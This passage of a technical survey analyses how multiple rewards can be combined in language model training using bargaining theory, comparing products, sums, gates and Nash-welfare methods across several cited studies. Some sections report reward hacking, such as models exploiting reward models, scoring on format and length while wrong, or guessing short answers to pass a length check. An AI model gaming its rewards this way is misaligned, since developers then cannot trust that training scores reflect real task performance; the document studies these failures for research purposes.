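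These axioms help us choose a rule once d is given, or predict how much an error in d will matter, but they don't determine which outcome d should be.

### When nobody can walk away

A reward model for harmlessness can't refuse a deal, and most user groups never take part in the bargaining. Users can stop using a product, but they usually can't veto a training run. So no outcome would follow from their disagreement, and the standard reason for respecting the disagreement point d, that a party would otherwise refuse the deal, doesn't apply. Han and colleagues' second reason for rejecting a compromise as the baseline has the same weakness, because it assumes that a satisfied group could decline to bargain.

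The objection doesn't hold everywhere. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers parties who might build or buy one AI system together, from a couple with a household robot to two nations. If they can't agree on its policy, they may each get their own machine, and the machines may then compete. Between nations, this could become an arms race that leaves less time for safety checks. Here d has a factual meaning, which is what each party expects from separate machines. The parties won't build a joint system that offers any of them less than that, even if it would be a fair compromise. They may still disagree about d if they have different beliefs about how the competition would go.

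Moral uncertainty is at the other extreme. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2019) ask how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. They model the decision as if the theories were bargaining over it, and give more influence to theories in which the person has more confidence. No real negotiation takes place, so the modeler has to choose the disagreement point. One candidate is a lottery that selects a single theory to follow, where each theory's probability equals the person's confidence in it.

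People who accept the objection can therefore keep the mathematics without interpreting d as the result of failed talks. They can instead treat d as the level from which everyone has an equal claim to improvement. Choosing that level takes a judgement, but so does adding rewards, because the developer has to decide how their units compare.

This reply is sound, but it changes which arguments for a baseline count. A group's bargaining power no longer justifies giving it a higher disagreement value. The fact that the reference policy came first doesn't justify using it as the baseline either, unless people are entitled to keep what it gave them. Such an entitlement may be plausible for users who rely on an existing service, but much less so for groups that happen to be favoured by the accidental biases of a model nobody has used yet. The lottery is easier to justify, because an equal chance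 of control is a recognisable idea of fairness even if nobody ever holds the draw. It would need some protection against parties whose favourite outcomes harm the others.

### Disagreement about the rule itself

Even parties who accept the same baseline may want different rules. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. The sum of their payoffs is largest when both choose B, and the smaller payoff is largest when both choose S. Tossing a shared coin between these two outcomes gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the largest product. With d at (0, 0), what the players get if they fail to coordinate, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same coin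 toss.

Each rule has a principle behind it, so two companies could reasonably disagree about which is fair and train their agents on different ones. When the agents meet, one may insist on B and the other on S, and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues found that learning methods known for producing cooperation failed in games of this type. Agents that could switch between several norms cooperated significantly more, but some failures remained because an agent that accepts more norms is also easier to exploit. The researchers specified the agents' rules and rewards, so the results don't show which rules people favour.

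A single developer who trains one model for several groups avoids the failure to coordinate, but still has to pick a rule. Han and colleagues suggest first deciding which axioms matter in the application, then choosing the rule that satisfies them. That may work for choosing between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, but the axioms don't specify d.

The groups are unlikely to agree on d by comparing results. In the table at the start of this section, the first party does best under Nash with the reference policy, followed by the lottery, the worst outcomes and the refusals. The second party's order is the reverse. This always happens when two parties compare different Pareto-optimal outcomes, because one can only do better if the other does worse. The developer could ask the groups to agree on a baseline before anyone has computed the results, although a group that knows the reference policy serves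 it well will already favour that policy.

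## What happens when scores are multiplied response by response?

To find the Nash solution, a developer averages each reward over all of a policy's responses and then multiplies the averages. Many training methods that multiply rewards do this in the reverse order, multiplying the scores for each response and then averaging the products. The two orders can favour opposite policies.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two rewards, and gains are measured from zero. One policy gives each of the first two responses half the time, and another always gives the third.

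| Policy | Average rewards | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The gap between the last two columns is the covariance of the scores:

average of r_1·r_2 = V_1·V_2 + Cov(r_1, r_2).

Under the coin toss, one score is high whenever the other is low, so the covariance is −0.25, which exactly cancels the product of the averages.

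The right order for a developer to use depends on whether one response can make up for another. If the rewards stand for accuracy and safety, every response has to meet both standards, and a safe but useless answer doesn't make up for an accurate but dangerous one. If they stand for two groups of readers, one of which likes comic stories and the other sad ones, the groups can take turns, and both may prefer that to always getting stories that only partly please them.

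Multiplying response by response is also easier to implement, because each response gets a single number that an ordinary training algorithm can use. A mixture of policies then scores the weighted average of their scores, so choosing between two policies at random never scores higher than the better one. Changing a reward's unit still doesn't affect which policy scores highest, and only changes the relative weight of the KL penalty.

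Taking the square root of the product can't change the Nash solution, but it can change which policy is preferred when scores are multiplied response by response. For example, one policy might score (1, 1) half the time and (0, 0) otherwise, while another always scores (0.6, 0.6). Their products average 0.5 and 0.36, which favours the first policy. The square roots of those products average 0.5 and 0.6, which favours the second, more reliable policy. A logarithm would favour it even more strongly.

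### Turning rewards into a chance of being good

A Bradley–Terry reward can't go straight into such a product, because its zero is arbitrary and its values can be negative. Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by turning each reward into a probability. They call a response good on a property if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of this is

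p_i = σ(r_i − r_i^ref).

The goal is for the trained model to answer as the original model would if someone kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying the original probability of each response by p, its chance of being good, and then rescaling. Raising p to the power 1/γ makes the selection stricter when γ is below 1 and looser when γ is above 1. Training on a score u with a KL penalty of weight γ multiplies the original probability by exp(u/γ), up to rescaling, so the score that produces this policy is u = log p.

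With several properties, the goal is a response that is good on all of them. Separate reward models give only the separate chances, so Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on one property is independent of the judgements on the others. The chances then multiply, and the training score is

u = log σ(r_1 − r_1^ref) + … + log σ(r_n − r_n^ref).

Adding these logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities.

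In their example, a balanced response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties. An unbalanced one has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. The raw rewards, measured from the references, are 2.20 and 2.20 for the balanced response and −0.20 and 4.60 for the unbalanced one. Both pairs sum to about 4.4, so training on the raw sum doesn't favour either response. The chance of being good on both properties is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for the unbalanced one. With γ = 1, training on the transformed score therefore multiplies the balanced response's probability by a factor about 1.8 times as large as the unbalanced one's.

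The independence assumption hardly affects this example. However the judgements are related, the chance of passing both is between 0.80 and 0.90 for the balanced response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the other. The assumption matters more for middling responses. Two chances of 50% give 25% if the judgements are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. It is 50% if the two reward models measure the same thing, so duplicate reward models distort this product as well.

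### The reference as a hidden weight

The weight on a small improvement in r_i is the slope of log σ(r_i − r_i^ref) with respect to r_i. This slope equals 1 − p_i, the chance that the response isn't good on property i. For the unbalanced response, the weights are 0.55 on the weak property and 0.01 on the strong one. These weights never exceed 1, whereas a party's weight in the Nash solution grows without limit as its gain shrinks.

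Once a response is clearly better than the reference, further improvement adds almost nothing to its transformed score. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With γ = 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the second's probability relative to the first's by about 10, while training on the transformed score multiplies it by 1.01. They think the smaller factor is right, because people would hardly notice the difference between the responses and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

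The reference determines where this levelling off starts. If it's far above what the model can achieve, every p_i is small, log σ is nearly a straight line, and the method adds the raw rewards again. If it's far below, the property stops counting almost as soon as training begins. In the example, raising the second property's reference by three points reverses the preference, so the unbalanced response is favoured by about 1.3 to 1. When Wang and colleagues want training to concentrate on a property, they raise its reference instead of weighting the terms of the sum.

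Subtracting the reference removes the arbitrary constant, but the method isn't scale-invariant, because it takes the Bradley–Terry unit as given. If noisier raters had judged the first property and its fitted rewards were one sixth as large, the balanced response's advantage would shrink from 1.8 to about 1.1. If those rewards were one twentieth as large, the unbalanced response would be ahead. The method is partly defensible because p_i predicts how often raters would pick the response over the reference, which can be observed. But that frequency depends on the raters, including how careless they are, as well as on the response.

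### Helpful and harmless answers

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets from the AI company Anthropic, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each to train a small reward model and the other half to train a version of Google's PaLM 2.

They first trained on one reward at a time, using the stock refusals and the 85th percentile mentioned earlier as references. At every distance from the original model, models trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons than those trained on the raw reward, as judged by both a larger reward model not used in training and a separate language model. The transformed reward also reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a therapist or another professional.

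In one test that combined both rewards, the researchers drew up to 191 responses from the original model and kept the one with the highest combined score. They used the median score for each property as the reference. For reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They counted a response as a success if it beat the original model's median on both properties. They compared the combined score with a weighted sum of raw rewards, for which they tried nine weights and reported the best.

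The transformed score did better in both tests, and its responses had more balanced rewards. It was ahead even when the policy had barely moved from the original model and had little opportunity to exploit flaws in the rewards, so Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the advantage to how the rewards were combined. At larger distances from the original model, the gap widened as the model trained on the raw sum began to exploit the reward models.

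The measure of success favors the method, because beating the median on both properties is close to what the transformed score rewards. Choosing the sum's best weight by the same measure makes the comparison fairer, but a sum still can't require a response to pass on both properties. The judge was also trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

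In a further test on helpfulness alone, applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward, which confirmed that the reference matters. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts. Wang and colleagues say their references are probably not the best possible.

More recently, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) mentions the method among existing ways to combine rewards. Its own experiments, whose results appear below, use a cruder rule that credits a response only if it passes every check.

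### A product of user welfare and model welfare

In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a language model with the reward √(U·L), where they call U the user's welfare and L the model's. They give two main reasons for multiplying: the reward is zero if either side gets nothing, and an improvement counts for less when it goes to the side that is already better off.

In an appendix, they derive the formula from the power means. They require that a rule treat both sides alike, that it rise when either side gains, and that it be zero when either side has nothing. The last condition rules out every power mean with p above 0. They choose p = 0, the product, but every negative p meets the same conditions as long as both scores are positive. Only the product is also independent of the separate units in which the two sides are scored, but they don't require that.

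"Model welfare" here has nothing to do with whether a model can suffer. Both quantities are weighted sums of scores for the response.

| Component | Weight in U | Weight in L |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Little time spent reading the reasoning | 0.3 | – |
| Correct format | – | 0.2 |
| Quality of the payoff table | – | 0.2 |

Before answering, the model writes a payoff table as part of its reasoning. In it, the model estimates what the user and the model would each get from a direct answer, a clarifying question or an answer with a follow-up question, for both clear and vague requests. It should then choose the option that is best for both, which the paper defines as the one with the largest geometric mean of the two payoffs. During training, however, the model is instructed to maximise their sum.

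Because U and L are themselves sums, a response can earn a reward without being correct. A wrong answer with full marks for everything else has U = 0.5 and L = 0.6, which gives a reward of 0.55 out of 1. The reward is zero only when U or L is zero, and both include points that are easy to earn.

Zhu and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety prompts, and compared the product of U and L with their equally weighted sum. Each cell below gives U first, then L.

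| Task | Trained on the sum | Trained on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.292, 0.626 | 0.417, 0.611 |
| Writing | 0.397, 0.780 | 0.465, 0.753 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618, 0.798 | 0.656, 0.816 |
| Safety prompts | 0.620, 0.804 | 0.622, 0.824 |

They report an average improvement of 7.2% in "social welfare", the same square root that the model was trained to increase. More surprisingly, on all four tasks, training on the product also gave a higher sum of U and L than training on the sum itself, for example 1.028 instead of 0.918 in mathematics. The sum-trained model had evidently not reached the best sum available to it, so the comparison partly measures how well each training run went, not just which objective is better. The product may be easier to optimise, but these results don't establish that.

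Three people also rated answers from 1 to 5. The new model averaged 4.15, compared with 3.46 for the original and 3.73 for a version trained only on example answers. The raters didn't see answers from the model trained on the sum. Their ratings correlated strongly with √(U·L), but may well have correlated with the plain average of U and L too.

### Products as gates

The most common reason for multiplying scores in training is to stop a model from earning points for secondary qualities when its answer is wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training with reinforcement learning, describes a weighted sum in which the model earned points for grounding its answer in sources whether or not the answer was correct. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in mathematics, where the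 total score rose quickly because format and length improved, while accuracy stayed low.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. One reward model scores how helpful a response is, from 0 to 1. Another scores how well it follows the safety policy, giving 0 for severe violations and intermediate values for minor ones. A very helpful answer that severely violates the policy therefore earns 0. If the scores were added, it would earn as much as a safe but useless answer.

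A plain refusal is safe but not very helpful, so the product alone would reward it little more than a dangerous answer. The helpfulness score therefore also counts indirect help, such as explaining the refusal and offering safe alternatives, so that a good response to a forbidden request can receive a high reward. Between the extremes, the product still trades safety against helpfulness. For example, a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 receives the same reward as a perfectly safe one that is half as helpful.

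Yuan and colleagues compared this training with the older approach of teaching a model when to refuse, using two models that otherwise had the same training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the model trained with the new approach gave safer answers to requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about equally safe answers to the rest. But the new approach also changed the example answers used before reinforcement learning, and the older approach didn't train on a sum of the scores, so the results don't isolate the effect of multiplying.

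A developer can get the same effect as multiplication with an explicit condition, or gate. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) trains agents that repair software, and skips all the lower-priority rewards if an agent fails to produce a patch. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that a product and a gate can give identical scores. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the score is then multiplied by a factor that penalises length. If that factor is 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.8 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting 0.2 only when the answer is correct gives the same scores.

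Gating and multiplying differ when R can take any value, as with a learned reward model, because only a gate then needs a threshold. In the paper's test with such a model, multiplying kept length under control without lowering the task reward. But if a response has a reward of −2, multiplying it by 0.5 as a penalty for excessive length raises it to −1. A developer therefore has to add a constant first to make the reward positive, and the choice of constant affects how much length counts.

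Direct comparisons between products and sums have had mixed results. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trains models that handle images and text to decide when to reason at length. It multiplies scores for that decision, the reasoning and the answer. The product beat the average of the three scores by 49.4 to 46.1 on MathVision, a test of mathematics with pictures, and by 2.3 and 3.1 points on two other tests. *Self-Harmony* (2025) compared its product with a sum whose weights matched the influence of each part in the product. On mathematics problems, the model learned slightly faster at first with the product, but reached about the same level with either method.

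### When one zero hides everything else

Multiplying pass/fail scores works as a gate because one failed check makes the reward zero, but this also removes information. A response that passes four checks out of five gets the same reward as one that passes none. GRPO learns only from differences within a group of responses, so a group in which every response scores zero provides no training signal. If a response passes each of five independent checks half the time, it passes all five 3% of the time, and in 78% of groups of eight, no response passes all five.

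Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, demonstrate this with a small programming puzzle that has 60 checks. A policy trained on the product of the checks never reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program, even after 512,000 attempts. Training on the average, which is the share of checks passed, reached that level in seven of fifteen runs. However, a policy trained on the average can still almost always fail an individual check. In one version of the puzzle, such policies passed 98% of the checks after 153,600 attempts but had only a 0.03% chance of passing one particular check.

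On realistic tasks, the difference was usually small. The table shows how often a response passed every check, in per cent.

| Task | Trained on the product | Trained on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs, smaller model | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Short Python programs, larger model | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| Competition programming | 23.6 | 23.3 |
| Instructions with up to five constraints | 56.4 | 57.1 |
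| Instructions at four difficulty levels | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| Mathematics with constraints, no reasoning | 20.2 | 19.3 |
| Mathematics with constraints, with reasoning | 22.6 | 30.7 |

Yamashita and colleagues propose a third method, which treats one response as better than another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. This method had a higher success rate than either reward in every row, and in the puzzle it reached the 90% mark in all fifteen runs. But it provides no training signal when the responses in a group all pass different sets of checks and none of those sets contains another.

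A score of zero can do more damage than slowing down training. Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens (word fragments). Their rule for passing both checks takes the smaller score, which equals the product when each score is 0 or 1. These are the results for a four-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Solved in four attempts | Average length in tokens | Correct and short |
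|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 310 | 12% |
| Average of both | 22% | 9 | 21% |
| Product of both | 22% | 9 | 21% |
| Correctness, with a bonus for brevity | 58% | 175 | 33% |

Under both the average and the product, the model stopped working out problems and guessed instead. In a simplified example, suppose a long solution is right 60% of the time but always fails the length check, while a bare guess is right 20% of the time and always passes. Adding the scores gives the long solution 0.6 and the guess 1.2, and multiplying them gives 0 and 0.2. A short but genuine solution would beat the guess under either rule, but the model has to produce one first, and the product doesn't reward the long solutions from which a short one might develop. As a result, the model trained on the product produced fewer answers that were both correct and short than the one trained with a bonus, even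 though the product rewarded only such answers.

The bonus rule pays 0 for a wrong answer, ½ for a correct long one and 1 for a correct short one. The long solution is then worth 0.3 on average and the guess 0.2. This is still a product, because the reward is proportional to

correctness × (brevity + 1).

In bargaining terms, it lowers the zero point for brevity from 0 to −1 and leaves the zero point for correctness at 0, so only a wrong answer can reduce the reward to zero.

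Li and colleagues also tried a deliberately useless second reward, which favored negative answers even though these are correct for only about 5% of the problems. With the rewards multiplied, the larger model solved 5% of problems in four attempts, compared with 63% when it trained with the bonus. Adding the rewards with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked for the larger model but failed for a smaller one. All the second rewards in these experiments were artificial, and most of the models were small, so it isn't clear how often developers would see failures this severe.

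*SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses the same remedy when it scores a model's reasoning. For each kind of bad step, such as a redundant or mistaken one, it multiplies the reward by 1 − λr, where r is the share of steps of that kind and λ is less than 1. With λ = 0.5, a response made up entirely of redundant steps would lose only half its reward to that factor.

Such a floor suits a main task with secondary qualities, but someone has to decide which reward represents the main task. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and select the one that changes the model least, on the theory that easily exploited rewards cause larger changes. This method selected correctness in all their settings. But if two requirements are both essential, such as accuracy and safety, a floor under either one would reward the model even when it fails that requirement.

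## What happens when the average rewards of user groups are multiplied?

User groups, unlike accuracy and safety, can take turns being favored, so a developer should average each group's reward over the whole policy before multiplying, as the Nash solution requires. Zhong and colleagues worked out how to do this from each group's comparisons. They published their method in 2024 and have since revised it, changing where they set the zero of each reward.

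### One reward per group

In the earlier example of two groups and three answers, pooled comparisons don't distinguish between the answers. With a separate reward for each group, the middle answer has a product of ½ × ½ = ¼ and the others have 0, so the middle answer wins.

The example is less convincing than it looks, because a policy that picks among the three answers at random also gives each group ½ on average, so its product is also ¼. The middle answer wins only because the method considers deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. In the first version, the middle answer was worth 1 − ε to both groups. With ε = 0.1 it is better than a random choice, but pooling would also choose it, because people would prefer it to either of the others 59% of the time. Pooling does more harm when the groups differ in size. If the first group made up 70% of the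 population in the original example, its favourite answer would beat the middle one by 55% to 45%, so pooling would choose that answer and the second group would get nothing.

The method represents each group's reward as a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response, such as the numbers in the last layer of a language model. It assumes that all the groups' weights lie in a shared space of only r dimensions. It estimates that space from all the groups' comparisons together, so each group needs only enough data to estimate its own weights within it.

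The method next draws a confidence region around the estimated rewards. For each policy, it finds the lowest product of averages across the rewards in that region, then chooses the policy with the highest such product. Suppose policies A and B both give the first group a gain of 6, while the second group gains 5 ± 0.5 under A and 6 ± 4 under B. The estimated products are 30 for A and 36 for B, but the cautious ones are 27 and 12, so the method chooses A. This caution protects against responses that score well only because few people compared them. It also counts against responses that a group likes but has rarely had a chance to compare.

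For M groups with n comparisons each, the guarantee has this form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's Nash welfare (the measure based on the product) falls short of the best by at most a constant times

C* · √((r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n).

C* is small when the data cover the kinds of responses that the best policy gives. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The middle term comes from learning the common space. The groups share this learning, so with d = 24 and r = 3 the term falls from 229 for three groups to 29 for 24 groups. If the groups have different amounts of data, n is the smallest amount. In the revised version, the same bound holds for the sum and the minimum, so it is not a statistical reason to prefer the product.

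Zhong and colleagues ran a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine possible responses to each. Their method came closer to the best Nash welfare than pooling did at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party, and more data didn't close the gap for the pooled models. Its policies also had better sums and minimums than the pooled model's. But the researchers built the disagreement into the simulation, and they could check all 729 deterministic policies, whereas a language model has far too many possible policies to check.

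### A zero for every prompt or one for everybody

The first version takes each group's reward for a response and subtracts the score of that group's worst response to the same prompt. It then multiplies the groups' gains for each prompt and averages the products over prompts. Changing a reward's unit or adding a constant to it doesn't affect the choice. But the groups can't take turns across prompts, because a prompt on which one group gets its worst response contributes zero to the average.

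The revised version multiplies average rewards, so a policy can favour one group on some prompts and another group on others. It measures all parties' gains from the same constant, C_0, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a different C_0 may change the winner. A nonzero C_0 also makes the result depend on the rewards' units again, as any nonzero constant shared by all rewards would.

The revised version's guarantee requires comparisons that cover only the best policy's responses. The first version's guarantee also requires comparisons that cover each party's worst responses, because an error in the zero point is also an error in the gain measured from it. Developers rarely collect many comparisons among terrible answers.

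### No coalition could do better with its share

The strongest fairness argument for the product concerns what groups of parties could achieve by themselves. Let U_i(q) be party i's average reward, measured from its zero, under a lottery q over responses or policies. Let p be the lottery with the largest product. Because of proportional fairness, the parties' proportional changes in moving from p to another lottery can't have a positive total. Party i's proportional change is U_i(q)/U_i(p) − 1, so for every lottery q

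U_1(q)/U_1(p) + … + U_n(q)/U_n(p) ≤ n.

Now suppose that each party owns an equal share of the probability, so that a coalition of s parties controls s/n of it. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, say that the coalition can object to p if some lottery q satisfies

(s/n) · U_i(q) ≥ U_i(p)

for all its members, with a strict inequality for at least one. A lottery to which no coalition can object is in the core.

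If a coalition of s members could object to p by proposing q, each member's ratio U_i(q)/U_i(p) would be at least n/s and at least one would be higher, so their ratios would add up to more than n. If rewards are never negative, the other parties' ratios aren't negative either, so the sum over everybody would also exceed n. This contradicts the inequality above, so p is in the core.

For a coalition of one, the result means that every party gets at least 1/n of the most it could get. In the running example with d = (0, 0), B gives the parties 6 and 8, while each would get only 5 if its favourite policy were used half the time. Maximizing the sum doesn't guarantee this. After the first reward's unit changes, the sum selects A, which gives the second party nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can fail the guarantee for larger coalitions. If nine people like only policy X and one likes only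 policy Y, it uses each policy half the time, although the nine people's share of the probability would let them use X 90% of the time. Maximizing the product does use X 90% of the time.

The proof depends on the zero in two ways. First, the coalition's members get U_i(q) with probability s/n, and the definition gives them zero otherwise. Second, outsiders' gains must be non-negative under every lottery the coalition might choose. This second condition fails when the disagreement point is the lottery for control, d = (5, 5). The Nash solution is then (6.25, 7.5), with gains of 1.25 and 2.5, while policy A would give gains of 5 and −5. The first party can object alone, because a probability of 1/2 of gaining 5 is worth 2.5, which is more than 1.25. The inequality still holds, since the ratios are 4 and −2, but the second party's negative ratio allows the first party's to be large. To restore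 the result, we would have to forbid coalitions from choosing lotteries that push anyone below d.

A very low zero meets the condition but weakens the guarantee. If we set the first party's zero at −30 in the running example, the Nash solution is C, where that party's average reward is 0. This is a gain of 30, while half the probability on A would give a gain of only 20, so C is in the core. The first party has no objection only because the definition compares C with getting −30 half the time. The core is a persuasive standard of fairness only if the zero is an outcome that a coalition would plausibly face when it doesn't control the choice.

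### Consensus statements, token by token

Blair and Larson apply this result to statements meant to reflect several people's opinions. They represent each person by a language model prompted with that person's opinion. The person's utility for a statement is the probability that this model would write it, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Probabilities can't be negative, so the core result applies.

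The method lists the possible statements as branches of a tree, with a limited number of next tokens at each point. It finds the lottery over complete statements with the largest product of expected utilities. It then generates text one token at a time, choosing each token with its probability under that lottery given the text so far. Blair and Larson prove that this reproduces the lottery exactly.

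An experiment tested the Nash lottery on a small artificial tree with three options at each of four steps, and measured how much each coalition could improve on the result. No coalition could improve on the Nash lottery, as the theorem predicts. When preferences were more polarised, coalitions could improve greatly on the statement with the largest sum of utilities, and their possible improvement on a uniform lottery grew with polarisation. The experiment confirms that the program works, but provides little evidence about whether people would find the statements fair.

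Whole-statement probabilities are also a strange measure of how much someone likes a statement. If a person's model gives each token a probability of 0.5 in one 50-token statement and 0.4 in another, the first counts as 70,000 times as good. When two people give each other's favourite statements almost no probability, the Nash lottery chooses a compromise only if each person values it more than half as much as their favourite. With 50 tokens, the compromise's tokens must on average be at least 98.6% as probable as the favourite's. Otherwise the lottery tosses a coin between the two favourites, which is fair by the definition of the core but hardly a consensus.

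The tree also becomes too large for text of ordinary length. Even with two choices per token, there are about 10¹⁵ statements of 50 tokens. Blair and Larson suggest choosing blocks of several tokens at once, which reduces the number of statements. The lottery is then in the core only relative to the statements that remain. They prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large, because the reduction may remove the statements that everyone values.

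In their experiments with real language models, they instead look for the single statement that is best for the person who likes it least. They score each statement by its highest perplexity among the participants' models; perplexity is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. On three topics, a search that keeps the four best partial statements at each step averaged 2.87, while the best of four ordinary samples averaged 6.35. The Habermas Machine, an earlier system that drafts statements and selects among them by vote, averaged 15.69. The size of the search's lead is not surprising, because it optimised the same quantity that the test measured and the Habermas Machine's statements came from a different model. In a separate comparison with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, the models' probabilities matched the ratings only weakly, though the match improved when the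 models were given more of each person's opinion.

Few experiments have compared the rules with real participants. In the first version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment by Michiel Bakker and colleagues, who also trained a language model to write consensus statements. The sum, the product and the minimum led to similar ratings, both on average and among the participants who disagreed most. Zhong and colleagues attribute the similarity to the particular data and say that the experiment neglected the zero point.

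### Logarithms for social groups

Language models that adapt to a user's profile can become less accurate for some groups. In *TriAlign*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to correct this with a training objective based on Nash welfare. They simulate 75 social groups, defined by attributes such as gender, age and social class. Eight copies of a model, each with a profile from a different group, answer the same question over up to four rounds and receive feedback on how their answers differ. The reward for each answer combines accuracy and fit with the user's preferred style, minus a penalty for being more or less accurate than the other copies.

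If R_i is the total reward that copy i collects, with later rounds counting for less, the training maximises the average over questions of

(1/m) · [sum over the m copies of R_i + λ·log(R_i + ε)].

The logarithm applies to the total for each question, not to a group's average over all questions, so maximising this objective doesn't give the Nash solution. Suppose that in one case two groups each get 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the rest, and in a second case one group always gets 0.7 and the other always gets 0.3. The sum of rewards is the same in both cases, but the product of averages is higher in the first, at 0.25 against 0.21. The average sum of logarithms is −2.41 in the first case and −1.56 in the second, so TriAlign's objective is higher for the unequal groups, because variation between questions lowers it just as inequality between groups does. The penalty can also make R_i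 negative, which leaves the logarithm undefined unless ε is large enough.

Nguyen and colleagues train the model to imitate the recorded answers rather than optimising the formula directly. Each answer's weight includes the factor (Q + ε)^(λ/β), where Q is the reward expected from that answer onwards and β is a constant. This factor favours proportional improvement among answers to the same question, but across groups it gives more weight to examples from a group that already does well. The Nash solution would give more weight to the group with the smaller gain. If λ = β, for example, an answer with Q = 0.8 gets about four times the factor of one with Q = 0.2.

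The logarithmic term still improved the results for a four-billion-parameter model. The table shows accuracy in per cent on StereoSet, a test of social bias, and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

| Version | StereoSet, average | StereoSet, worst group | MMLU-Pro, average | MMLU-Pro, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 21.7 | 76.7 | 71.4 |
| Without the logarithmic term | 70.8 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 71.3 |
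| Without the consistency penalty | 73.9 | 68.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| Full method | 78.8 | 77.3 | 80.5 | 80.0 |

The improvement wasn't uniform. On MMLU-Pro with the preferred style stated in the prompt, the worst group was still 7.4 points below the average, compared with 8.1 before training. A method that first generates a neutral answer and then adapts it to the user had a gap of 1.7 points, although its worst group was no more accurate than TriAlign's. Language models simulated the users, and each result is the average of two runs. The task also involves little bargaining, because a correct answer for one group takes nothing away from another.

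Groups do have conflicting preferences in Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*. Their method, DISCA, represents a country by four simulated people based on survey data. It moves a model's answers to moral dilemmas towards the average of the four, then searches nearby for an answer that none of them strongly dislikes. The paper describes this search as "bargaining-inspired" and cites both Nash and Kalai and Smorodinsky, but the search uses neither solution. It measures how much closer each answer is to each simulated person's view than the original model's answer was, counts losses more heavily than gains, and averages the results.

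DISCA reduced the distance from human answers by 3% to 24% across seven models and 20 countries. The bargaining step did not contribute to this by the main measure, since the average distance fell slightly for all seven models, by at most 0.0042, when Dao-Sy and colleagues removed it. Most of the improvement came from the four simulated people and from pulling each answer towards DISCA's earlier answers for the same country.

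### Computing a product of averages

Standard reinforcement learning needs a fixed reward for each response, but the product of the groups' average rewards can't be written as the average of any fixed reward. Under a fixed reward, a mixture of two policies can't have a higher average reward than the better of the two, but the coin toss between A and C has a larger product than either A or C.

Developers usually solve this by updating the reward during training. They estimate each party's current gain, train for a while on the sum of the parties' rewards weighted by 1/(V_i − d_i), and then estimate the gains again. Blair and Larson use a version of this, the Frank–Wolfe method, which finds the best option under the current weights and moves part of the way towards it.

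In the running example with d = (0, 0), suppose training starts from a mixture of 80% A and 20% C, which gives average rewards of (8, 2). The weights are 1/8 and 1/2, so A, B and C score 1.25, 4.75 and 5. C scores highest, so the first step goes towards C, and moving halfway gives (4, 6). The weights are now 1/4 and 1/6 and the scores are 2.5, 2.83 and 1.67, so the next step goes towards B. Moving a third of the way to B gives (4.67, 6.67), where B again scores highest, and further steps approach B. The steps must be partial because a full step to C would have left the first party with no gain and an infinite weight.

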